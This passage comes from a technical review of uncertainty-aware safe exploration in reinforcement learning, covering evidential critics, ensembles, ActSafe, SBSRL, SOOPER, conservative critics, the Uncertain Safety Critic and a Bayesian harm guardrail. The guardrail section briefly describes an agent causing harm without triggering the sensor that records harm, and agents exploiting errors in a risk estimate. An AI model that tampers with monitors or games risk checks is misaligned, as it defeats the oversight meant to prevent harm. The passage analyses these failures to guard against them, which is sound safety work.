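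*ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing medical scans, instead has the network predict the size, mean and scatter of an imaginary sample, then uses them to update a prior by the usual Bayesian formulas. A sample of size n adds n to ν and n/2 to α, so ν is no longer free once α is known. But the network learns α, through the likelihood, from how heavy the tails of the targets are. For a safety critic, the heaviness may depend more on how randomly the robot's contacts turn out than on how often the robot has tried the action.

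*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that when an evidential network is very uncertain about an example, the training signal from that example can shrink to zero. The paper adds a term to restore the signal. A safety critic with this fault could stop learning about the actions it is least sure of. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a similar fault in classifiers and strong sensitivity to the regulariser's weight.

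The most convincing defence is that a gate may not need a true variance. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model clicks on search results, accepts the theoretical criticism but keeps the method as a useful heuristic. Meinert and colleagues also call it a heuristic, but they consider it valuable where high uncertainty only leads the system to reject a decision and fall back on human supervision. SEVI's gate similarly needs only a score that tends to be higher for unreliable predictions, and its thresholds come from test runs. The objection is much more serious for a designer who wants to use the variance in a quantile rule and claim 90 percent confidence.

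### Choosing between the methods

Ensembles have a clearer connection to missing data, but their spread isn't automatically a correct belief either. If an agent has tried an action 18 times without a failure, every bootstrapped dataset also contains no failures for that action. Networks that reproduced the observed failure rate would all predict zero risk, with no spread, whereas the Beta(1, 19) belief has a mean risk of 0.05. Real networks start from different random weights, which adds some disagreement, but the designer has to decide how different those weights should be.

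*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) measures this effect in simple linear models with more parameters than data points. Away from the training data, the variance of an ensemble of 256 models was proportional to the square of the initial weight scale. It matched the correct Bayesian variance only when that scale equalled the scale of the prior. By choosing the initial weight scale, the designer of an ensemble therefore sets the size of its uncertainty in unfamiliar regions, often without realising it.

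Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) trained ensembles to predict quantities from particle physics. When the networks were too small, every member overestimated in the same places, and averaging their predictions didn't help. Larger networks removed most of the bias. An ensemble of safety critics that are all too simple to recognise a hazard could likewise rate it as safe.

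The following table compares the methods, with the costs from Shithil and Liu's USB tests.

| Method | Cost | Source of the uncertainty | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five networks to train and store; 8.2 ms | Differences in initial weights and, with bootstrapping, in training data | Misses shared errors; size depends on the initial weights where data are missing |
| Dropout | One network, ten runs; 4.2 ms | Random removal of units | Tends to be overconfident; may not react to new behaviour |
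| Evidential output | One run of the critic; 2.6 ms | Parameters learned from the loss | Likelihood can't separate noise from missing data; depends on the regulariser and on how training proceeds |

For a robot like the one in the USB task, which has 100 milliseconds for each decision, a small ensemble is probably the better starting point if the designer has the resources to train it. Its members' disagreement at least comes from fitting the same data differently. SEVI's better scores are a good reason to test an evidential critic as well, preferably with the same gate and recovery policy.

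When five networks are too slow to run, Shen and colleagues suggest training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network can learn this spread because it is trained on several predictions for each input. In image classification, its uncertainty fell as the data grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images. The robot would need to run only one network, but the designer would still have to train all of them, and the evidential network would reproduce any error the others share.

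## Exploring with many plausible models of the environment

An agent can learn a dynamics model of its environment instead of using a safety critic to predict risk directly. A dynamics model is a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the actual next state is this prediction plus random noise. The agent can then simulate many episodes of a policy and calculate the policy's failure probability or expected cost in that model.

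When data are scarce, many models are plausible, and each implies its own failure probability for the same policy. A belief over models is therefore also a belief about the risk of every policy, including policies the agent has never tried. In grid worlds, Dirichlet counts can represent this belief. For continuous states, a common choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For each state and action, it gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past data and larger further away. Its kernel function sets how strongly an observation at one point affects predictions at another. In larger problems, designers usually train an ensemble of neural networks as dynamics models and use their disagreement as σ.

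Simulating each model separately also avoids the averaging mistake in the earlier pit example, so the agent correctly finds a one-half chance of getting stuck.

### One uncertainty with two uses

The methods in this section use the same uncertainty to limit where the agent goes and to decide what it should investigate. Suppose a robot car's expected cost must not exceed 10 per episode, and the car is considering three policies.

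| Policy | Expected cost across the plausible models | Total uncertainty along the route |
|---|---|---|
| Slow loop | 1 to 2 | 0.5 |
| Fast loop | 3 to 8 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 4 to 20 | 9 |

A cautious agent rules out the shortcut because its cost is 20 in the worst plausible model. An agent that used the average cost might allow it. Of the other two policies, the fast loop is more informative, so the cautious agent collects data by driving it. If both routes have the same slippery surface, those data may rule out the models in which the shortcut's cost is 20. Once the shortcut's highest plausible cost falls below 10, the agent can take it too.

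Earlier methods had parts of this design. SAMBA (2020) combined a Gaussian process model with a limit on the worst outcomes and a preference for unfamiliar states. The distributional reachability certificate (2022) allowed for model errors when estimating the states from which an agent could stay safe, and added a backup policy.

### ActSafe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, developed this approach into an algorithm with a proof of safety. After n episodes, ActSafe treats a model f as plausible if

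|μₙ(s, a) − f(s, a)| ≤ βₙσₙ(s, a)

for every state and action, and for every coordinate of the state. The multiplier βₙ makes this band wide enough to contain the true dynamics throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ.

Let J(π, f) be the expected total cost of an episode under policy π in model f. ActSafe calculates the pessimistic cost

Pₙ(π) = max J(π, f),

where the maximum is over all plausible models. If the true dynamics are among them, the policy's true expected cost can't be higher than Pₙ(π).

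The agent starts with at least one policy that is known to be safe. It adds a new policy π to its safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

Pₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

Here d is the cost limit and D is an upper bound on how much the cost of π could exceed that of π′. D grows with the difference between the two policies' actions, so the safe set expands in small steps.

ActSafe ignores the task's reward during the first phase of learning. In each episode, it picks the safe policy with the highest expected sum of σ along its route, assuming the plausible model in which that sum is largest. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. As and colleagues separate the phases because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

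The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the dynamics and cost change smoothly, and that the designer knows a bound B on how irregular the dynamics are, as measured by the kernel. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. This guarantee is more useful during learning than the one for Risk-aware Cautious RL, which holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. The cost of an individual episode can still exceed the limit, because the guarantee covers only the expected cost.

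The theorem also shows that ActSafe eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by safe expansion. However, its bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The bound is therefore more useful as a proof that the search ends than as an estimate of training time.

### How much the pessimism contributed

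No one can compute the worst case over every function in the band, so As and colleagues approximated it in their experiments. With Gaussian processes, they simulated a set of trajectories and used the highest cost among them. They tested this on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. For the pendulum, the cost was the amount by which the angular speed exceeded 6, and the limit on the cost was zero.

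ActSafe stayed within the safety limits during ten episodes of exploration. The same algorithm with only the mean model broke them, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety limits. The comparison with the mean-only version shows that the margin for uncertainty prevented violations. Mitta and colleagues' grid-world tests had no comparison of this kind. As and colleagues didn't test a mean model with a stricter fixed limit, however, so their results don't show that the margin had to depend on uncertainty. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than the two unsafe methods.

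For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They also replaced the worst case with a penalty, adding λσ to the cost of each step and tuning λ. On simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, ActSafe exceeded the limit much less than the baselines did, but its reward was slightly lower than that of the best baseline.

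In these tasks, the agent spent the first 200,000 of its 5 million training steps collecting data in a warm-up period, when violations weren't penalised. As and colleagues compare this to collecting data under supervision. If a single crash would destroy a robot, avoiding one during those first 200,000 steps is the hardest part of the problem.

Staying within safe limits can also make exploration faster. In a version of the cart task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned the dynamics well enough in one million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues suggest that OPAX took longer because it had a much larger set of states to explore.

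### Sampling-Based Safe RL

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst case over a continuous band with a finite list of sampled models. In each episode, their algorithm, SBSRL, looks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward in the mean model, subject to two conditions:

J(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model m = 1, …, M

U(π) ≥ e.

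The first condition requires the policy to be safe in all M models, with a margin Δ. In the second, U(π) is the expected sum of σ along the policy's route, and e is the minimum uncertainty the agent must encounter.

SBSRL draws the models from a Gaussian process before it has any data from the task. As data arrive, it clips each sampled function to the current band by moving any value outside it to the nearest edge. The models therefore become more alike, and more policies pass in all of them.

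The minimum on U(π) replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase. It has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already passes through uncertain states. Otherwise, SBSRL looks for the safe policy with the highest reward that is informative enough to meet it. When no safe policy meets the minimum, the agent has little left to learn within the safe set, so it stops exploring and chooses by reward alone. On the pendulum task, SBSRL found a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing reward.

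The theory requires each sampled model to stay the same for the whole episode. The main Gaussian process experiments use a method that requires less computation, also used in ActSafe, which draws a new prediction at every step. Redrawing brings back the averaging mistake. Suppose the agent simulates 30 trajectories in the pit with the ramp. If each trajectory keeps its own model, the chance that the ramp works in all 30 is less than one in a billion. If the simulator redraws the ramp at every attempt, there is a 97 percent chance that all 30 trajectories have escaped after ten attempts, so the agent would probably conclude that the pit is safe.

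Vignola and colleagues compared the two methods on the pendulum and cart tasks. Redrawing the models gave about the same reward as keeping them fixed, and neither method broke the limit. Redrawing is more dangerous in tasks like the pit.

### What agreement among 20 models shows

Suppose a designer has a fixed policy, draws 20 models independently from the belief, and finds that the policy is safe in all of them. Let q be the share of the belief made up of models in which the policy is unsafe. The chance of drawing 20 models in which it is safe is (1 − q)^20. This is below 5 percent if q is greater than

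1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The designer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the models in which the policy is unsafe have a total probability of at most about 14 percent under the belief. The next table gives the same limit for other numbers of models.

| Models drawn, all safe | 95% upper limit on the unsafe share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

This limit applies to the designer's belief and does not directly constrain safety in the real environment. If the belief is wrong, a policy could be safe in models that make up 99 percent of it and still be unsafe in reality.

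The calculation also fails if the agent used the same 20 models to choose the policy. Suppose it considers 1,000 policies, each with a 30 percent probability of being unsafe under the agent's belief. Each policy has a 0.7^20, or 0.08 percent, chance of being safe in all 20 models. If the results for different policies are independent, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes, and with 10,000 policies it is almost certain that at least one does. The agent would then choose a policy that passed all 20 checks but still has a 30 percent probability of being unsafe under its belief.

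An optimiser can exploit the gaps between the models even more effectively. For example, a patch of ice might lie anywhere along a road, and each sampled model puts it in a different place. A policy optimised against 20 models can learn to brake at those 20 places and speed up in between. Drawing more models narrows the gaps, but the optimiser will still search for those that remain.

One remedy is to draw 20 new models after the agent has chosen its policy. The policy didn't depend on them, so the 14 percent limit is valid again. But if the policy fails and the agent keeps trying new ones until one passes, the designer has to account for the repeated tests. The designer can instead account for all the candidates from the start. With 1,000 candidates and 20 models, this raises the 95 percent limit on the unsafe share from 14 to 39 percent for whichever policy the agent chooses.

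Vignola and colleagues solve the problem by having SBSRL draw enough models that, with high probability, at least one of them is close to the true dynamics at every state and action. Any policy that is safe in that model by a sufficient margin is also safe in reality. The agent doesn't need to know which model it is, because the policy has to pass in all of them. The proof relies on the sample containing such a model, rather than on the share of models in which a policy passes. Whether the sample contains one doesn't depend on the policy, so optimising the policy against the sample can't invalidate the proof.

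### The price of a close model

Let ζ be the largest prediction error of the close model in any coordinate of the state. The safety margin is

Δ = ζ√k · T²C/σ₀,

where k is the number of coordinates, T the episode length, C the highest cost per step and σ₀ the standard deviation of the noise. One factor of T appears because the prediction can be wrong at each of T steps. The other appears because each error can change the cost of all the steps that follow.

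With four coordinates, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, the margin is 200,000ζ. The margin stays below 1 only if the close model's error is less than 0.000005 everywhere. If a single draw had a one-in-a-million chance of being that accurate, SBSRL would need about three million models for 95 percent confidence, and the real chance could be much smaller. A larger ζ requires fewer models but a larger margin, which rules out more policies.

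The experiments with Gaussian processes used only 30 models. Vignola and colleagues call their bound conservative and report that far fewer models were enough in practice. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode of both swing-up tasks over five runs, while a version that checked only the mean model exceeded it in both tasks. This is good evidence that checking several models helps, but the theorem doesn't explain why 30 were enough.

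For larger problems, SBSRL uses an ensemble of five neural networks, to which the theorems don't apply. In tests on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, it stayed within the limits in all 25 runs of each task. Vignola and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive round an obstacle made of tyres. They limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions, but allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, the average energy lost stayed within the limit. A version that used only the mean of its estimates of this energy loss lost more energy in collisions.

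Even if the five networks were independent draws from a correct belief, their agreement that a fixed policy is safe would only limit the unsafe share to 45 percent. The ensemble's good results therefore probably depend on the data used to prepare it. For the car, these data were 25,000 real transitions recorded under a safe policy.

### Falling back on a known safe policy

An agent that already has a safe policy can use it as a backup while it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that follows a new policy as long as it could still switch to the safe one without exceeding its cost limit.

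Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the safe policy afterwards. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the cost limit is 15 and the cost so far is 4. If the estimate for the proposed action is 9, the total is 13 and the agent takes the action. If the estimate is 12, the total is 16, so the safe policy takes over.

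The safe policy can still take over within the limit because the agent took its last action only after the same check showed that the action, followed by the safe policy, had an acceptable expected cost. This is a stronger safeguard than SEVI's gate, which doesn't check whether the recovery policy's own actions are safe. SOOPER estimates the expected cost by simulating the safe policy in the mean model and adding a cost for σ at each step. Wendl and colleagues prove that if the added cost is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the worst case over all plausible models.

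SOOPER trains the new policy in simulation, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the safe policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering a takeover if it can earn more by continuing. SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so the agent explores while pursuing reward.

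As a result, SOOPER's proof can bound the total reward lost over all of training. ActSafe's proof covers only the final policy, so its agent could perform very badly while it explores. SOOPER's average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues, and, with high probability, its expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the safe policies in simulators with deliberately incorrect dynamics, then continued learning with the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the limits throughout and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. On a real car, it started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled its reward over five runs without exceeding the cost limit. In Vignola and colleagues' later simulated tests, SBSRL achieved a higher reward than SOOPER while also staying within the limits.

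### What each method needs at the start

All three methods need prior knowledge that the agent can't obtain safely by itself.

| Method | Starting knowledge in the proof | Starting knowledge in the larger experiments |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | At least one safe policy | 200,000 steps of data, with violations not penalised |
| SBSRL | An initial model with a known error bound, and at least one policy that is safe with a margin in every model within the bound | Recorded data; for the car, 25,000 transitions under a safe policy |
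| SOOPER | A particular policy that is safe in every initially plausible model | A policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, such as 2 million transitions |

The proofs also need a bound on how irregular the dynamics can be. If the designer sets this bound too low, the plausible models may not include the real environment, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the bound is too high, the initial models may differ so much that no policy is safe in all of them. A designer rarely knows the right value for a real robot, so the initial data or simulator matters at least as much as the exploration rule.

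### Bounding harm under the true hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study the same problem for AI systems in general. They want to limit the probability of harm under the true hypothesis without knowing which hypothesis is true. Their guardrail is an admission rule that checks each action as the system runs. Each hypothesis, which they call a theory, predicts the observations and gives a probability of harm for each action. A theory's posterior is the probability that it is true given the data so far.

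Averaging over the theories can underestimate the danger if the true theory has a small posterior. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm. In their simpler rule, they choose the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and use that theory's harm probability as the bound.

To see why this works, let w and h be the posterior and harm probability of the chosen theory, and w* and h* those of the true one. The chosen theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so wh ≥ w*h*. With enough independent observations from a fixed source, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior, so w ≤ w*. Together, these inequalities give h ≥ h*. The result doesn't include a bound on how many observations are enough. It also assumes a fixed source, which an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns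 doesn't provide.

Their second rule allows for such data. It ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest, and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and the posteriors of all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule always keeps the true theory, so the bound holds at every step and for every action.

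The proof follows 1/w*, the inverse of the true theory's posterior. Suppose the next observation is z, and theory j has posterior wⱼ and gives z the probability Pⱼ(z). By Bayes' rule, the new value of 1/w* is

Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(z)/(w*P*(z)),

where P*(z) is the probability under the true theory. To average this over z, we multiply by P*(z), which cancels, and add up over all observations. The result is at most Σⱼ wⱼ/w* = 1/w*, so the inverse posterior doesn't rise on average. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, by a result called Ville's inequality. The true theory's posterior therefore stays above δ times its prior with probability at least 1 − δ.

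For example, suppose three theories had equal prior probabilities and now have posteriors of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02 given the data. Under these theories, the probabilities that a proposed action causes harm are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.6, respectively.

| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the belief | 0.024 | allow |
| 90% quantile | 0.01 | allow |
| Largest product of posterior and harm | 0.6 | refuse |
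| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | 0.05 | allow |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 0.6 | refuse |

For 95 percent confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The last rule in the table meets this condition, and it rejects the action because of a theory with only 2 percent of the belief. That theory has no effect on the quantile rule. A random sample of 20 models would miss the theory about two-thirds of the time, so such a guardrail has to search for dangerous theories rather than rely on random sampling.

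### When the bound is too cautious

The required α shrinks as the number of theories grows. Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward patterns, each with the same prior probability. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the game "exploded" and the episode ended, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. With this many theories, α would have to be below about 0.00005 for 95 percent confidence.

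In this test, with α near zero, the guardrail refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned too little for the bound to be useful. With α near 1, it refused few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as the plain average over theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse, but the bound guarantees nothing at those values.

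Even a guardrail that used the true harm probabilities still led to many deaths, because it allowed any action with up to a 10 percent chance of harm. If every action carried a 10 percent risk, 93 percent of 25-step episodes would end in an explosion.

More data don't always eliminate the excess caution, because refusals can become permanent here too. Some theories may fit everything the agent has observed but predict harm from an action that the guardrail always refuses. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

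A related problem arises if the data contain a record of harm instead of the harm itself. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the agent finds a way to cause harm without triggering the sensor, the data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories until the first such failure. If the correct theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

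The guarantee also requires a list of theories in which the true one has a positive prior probability. A Gaussian process gives every individual function a probability of zero, so SBSRL's proof relies instead on a model close to the truth. For a system that learns from text or images, no one can write out the full list or calculate the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the posterior and find the pessimistic theories. They warn that the agent might then learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate, much as an optimised policy can exploit the gaps between 20 sampled models.

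## Training the policy on an uncertain safety estimate

An admission rule checks an action after the policy proposes it. If the policy doesn't change, it keeps proposing the same dangerous actions, and the rule must reject them every time. Many methods therefore also use the safety critic to train the policy. The policy is usually a neural network that outputs an action, such as a steering angle. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it outputs actions with higher predicted reward and lower predicted cost.

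A policy update depends on the gradient of the critic's estimate, which is how quickly the predicted cost changes as the action changes. A filter only needs the estimate to fall on the correct side of the tolerance. A critic can therefore work well for filtering but poorly for policy updates, or the reverse.

### A price on predicted cost

The standard way to train a policy under a cost limit is the Lagrangian method. It charges the agent a price, λ, for each unit of expected cost above the limit d, and looks for the policy that maximises

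expected return − λ(expected cost − d).

After each round of training, the method updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)),

where η sets the size of the change. The price rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never becomes negative.

Suppose a car earns a return of 10v at speed v, has an expected cost of v², and can't go faster than 5. The cost limit is 4, so the best safe speed is 2. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the car's objective is 10v − λv². Its slope, 10 − 2λv, is zero at v = 5/λ, so λ has to reach 2.5 for the car to drive at 2. If λ starts at zero and the step size η is 0.05, the car first drives at full speed, with a cost of 25. After three updates, λ is about 2.1 and the cost is 5.7. λ keeps approaching 2.5, but the car is over the cost limit the whole way.

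The Lagrangian method therefore finds a safe policy by measuring how unsafe earlier policies were. An agent that must not fail early in training needs other protection, such as a critic that overestimates the cost.

### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to overestimate the failure probability. Its loss has the usual Bellman error and an extra term:

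α(average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions).

Minimising this term raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the estimated risk of actions in the agent's records. If the policy chooses the recorded actions, the two effects cancel.

For a critic that stores a separate value for each action, we can work out the size of the change. Let π be the probability that the policy chooses an action in some state, and b the action's share of the records for that state. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

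Q = Bellman target + α(π/b − 1).

With α = 0.05, if the policy chooses an action half the time but that action makes up only 5 percent of the records, the action's risk rises by 0.45. If the policy chooses an action 10 percent of the time and that action makes up half the records, its risk falls by 0.04. The average change over the policy's own choices is never negative.

This adds caution about unfamiliar behaviour but doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. The increase depends on the action's share of the records, not on how many records there are, so 5 attempts out of 100 have the same effect as 5,000 out of 100,000.

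The agent uses this critic both to train its policy with a Lagrangian objective and to filter actions. It redraws an action up to 100 times to find one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the drawn action with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the difference between the allowed failure probability and the recent failure rate. If the agent has recently failed more often than allowed, the threshold is negative, and the agent takes the lowest-risk action it has drawn, as estimated by the critic.

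Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the allowed failure probability, ζ the sampling error, Δ the amount of overestimation, δ the limit on how much one update can change the policy, and ε the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. The overestimate tightens the bound, which offsets some of the danger from changing the policy. But with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the last term is 1.4, so the bound on a probability exceeds 1 unless Δ is big enough to cancel much of that term.

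The five simulated test tasks included pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it and teaching a four-legged robot to walk. The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. One of those methods measured epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of safety critics. Its failure rate also fell to near zero, but much later than the conservative critic's. A bias that ignores the amount of data therefore did better than an actual uncertainty estimate, although the two methods differed in other ways and each result averages only four runs.

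The agent continued to fail even when the allowed probability of failure was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the critic early in training. The critic learns only from observed failures, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can overestimate the probability of failure.

### What the bias does to the gradient

How an overestimate affects training depends on the shape of the overestimate and on how the method sets the penalty weight. The next table shows the speed and penalty weight that the car from the earlier example, with a true cost of v², eventually reaches with three different critics.

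| Critic's estimate | Price set from observed cost | Price set from the critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| v² (correct) | speed 2, price 2.5 | speed 2, price 2.5 |
| v² + 3 | speed 2, price 2.5 | speed 1, price 5 |
| 9 + 0.1v² | speed 2, price 25 | the car slows towards a stop as the price keeps rising |

Adding 3 to every estimate from the critic leaves the gradient unchanged. If the Lagrange multiplier is updated from observed costs, this bias has no effect on the policy. If the multiplier is updated from the critic's estimates, the bias has the same effect as a stricter limit. Adding 4 or more would then make the limit impossible to meet, and the multiplier would rise indefinitely.

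The third critic overestimates the cost at every speed the car would normally use, up to about 3.2, but its slope is a tenth of the true one. When the Lagrange multiplier is set from observed costs, the car eventually finds the right speed, but the multiplier has to grow ten times as large. With η = 0.05, the car stays at full speed for ten updates before it starts to slow down, compared with one for the correct critic, even though the overestimate was meant to be cautious.

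Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative critics have this problem in practice. These critics raise costs over large regions, which blurs the boundary between dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions and gives the policy weak or misleading gradients. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes a related problem, in which heavy penalties for early violations trap the agent in a poor policy and deter it from exploring risky regions with high rewards.

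### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues propose the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which predicts expected cumulative cost instead of a failure probability. It is meant to overestimate costs only where it is uncertain, and most strongly where the predicted cost is also high.

USC measures uncertainty by how sensitive the critic's weights are to a particular example. Let g be the gradient of the critic's output with respect to its weights for that example, and gᵢ the same gradient for each example in the current minibatch, a small random sample of the agent's records. The score is

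u = gᵀ(Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹g,

where I is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high if few other examples in the minibatch depend on the same weights.

For a critic with a separate weight for each state-action pair, the score reduces to 1/(n + δ), where n is the number of times the pair appears in the minibatch. With δ = 0.1, the score is 0.91 for a pair that appears once and 0.099 for a pair that appears ten times. The score is therefore close to an inverse count, which is a sensible measure of how little data there is for a pair.

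However, it counts only the examples in the minibatch, not all the agent's records. An action that makes up one in a thousand records appears equally often in a minibatch whether the agent has tried it ten times or a thousand, so its average score doesn't fall as evidence accumulates. A neural network shares weights between examples, which complicates the calculation, but the sum still covers only the minibatch.

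USC converts the score into a weight:

w = log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above the minibatch average, otherwise 1).

In the example, the rare pair has a weight of 0.65, or 1.29 if its predicted cost is high. The common pair has a weight of 0.09, or 0.19 if its predicted cost is high. The weight multiplies a conservative term in the critic's loss. This term compares the recorded action with alternatives drawn uniformly from all possible actions.

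The printed formula for this term seems to have the wrong sign. Minimising it would lower the estimated cost of the random alternatives and raise that of the recorded action, which is the opposite of what Bharadhwaj and colleagues' loss does and contradicts the paper's explanation. Anyone using the method should check the published code.

USC's second part, refinement, is meant to stop unfamiliar regions from staying penalised forever. After each update, USC selects the most uncertain examples in the minibatch and finds each one's nearest neighbours among the records. It averages the neighbours' costs, giving closer ones more weight, and trains the critic towards this average. If one neighbour is at distance 1 with a cost of 0 and another is at distance 3 with a cost of 0.2, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the target is 0.05. A penalty discourages large changes to the critic's predictions.

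Refinement smooths the critic but adds no observations, so if a narrow hazard lies between two safe neighbours, the critic learns that the gap is safe. In the paper's notation, the neighbours' costs appear to cover a single step, whereas the critic should predict the total future cost. If so, an action that leads to a collision five steps later has no immediate cost, and refinement would pull its estimate towards zero.

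### USC's results

Bethell and colleagues trained agents on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. In the four car tasks, the agent drives to a goal or presses a button while avoiding hazards. FetchReach uses a robot arm, and HalfCheetah uses a running robot with a speed limit. The table gives the average cost per episode during training. The unconstrained agent uses the same learning algorithm without a safety critic.

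| Task | Limit | Unconstrained | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

The paper's main reported result is that USC reduces safety violations by about 40 percent. That figure comes from comparing USC with the unconstrained agent on CarButton1, where USC's cost was 37 percent lower (6.01 versus 9.50). On the same task, USC's cost was 8 percent higher than the conservative critic's and 20 percent above the limit. USC exceeded the cost limit in four of the six tasks.

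USC had a lower average cost than the conservative critic in the other five tasks, but the runs varied too much to support a firm conclusion. On CarGoal2, for example, USC's cost was 5.05 ± 1.27 and the conservative critic's was 5.28 ± 1.44. In every task, the difference was smaller than the conservative critic's ± value. The paper calls these values standard errors in the text and standard deviations in a figure. If they are standard errors, the standard deviation across runs is more than twice as large.

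The evidence for better task performance is somewhat stronger. In ten test episodes per task after training, USC completed every episode of both button tasks, while the conservative critic completed 70 and 80 percent. The plain critic had no cost on CarButton2, but it never pressed the button. But USC's costs in these tests were often far over the limit. On CarButton1 its average cost was 15.90, about twice the conservative critic's 7.90.

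Bethell and colleagues also compared the slopes of the critics' cost estimates with the true slopes on CarGoal2. The mean squared error was 0.10 for USC, 0.58 for the plain critic and 1.95 for the conservative critic, which supports their claim that conservative critics distort gradients. But on the same task, the agent with the conservative critic had a higher reward than the one with the plain critic (8.65 compared with 7.54) and a lower cost, so a more accurate gradient doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

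Without refinement, USC's average cost was higher than with it in all six tasks, and higher than the conservative critic's in all four car tasks. The uncertainty weight alone therefore doesn't seem to have made the car safer. The experiments didn't test a conservative critic with refinement but without the uncertainty weight, so they don't show whether the uncertainty score contributed to the final result.

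*SHAPO* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in the policy's own weights instead. It calculates the gradient at slightly altered weights, chosen to make the policy's performance look worse, and updates the policy with that gradient. This makes the updates pessimistic about weights that the data don't determine well. In its tests, this step mattered more for safe exploration when applied to the policy than to the critic, so the methods that concentrate on the critic may also benefit from adding caution to the policy.

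### Optimism with a limit on cost

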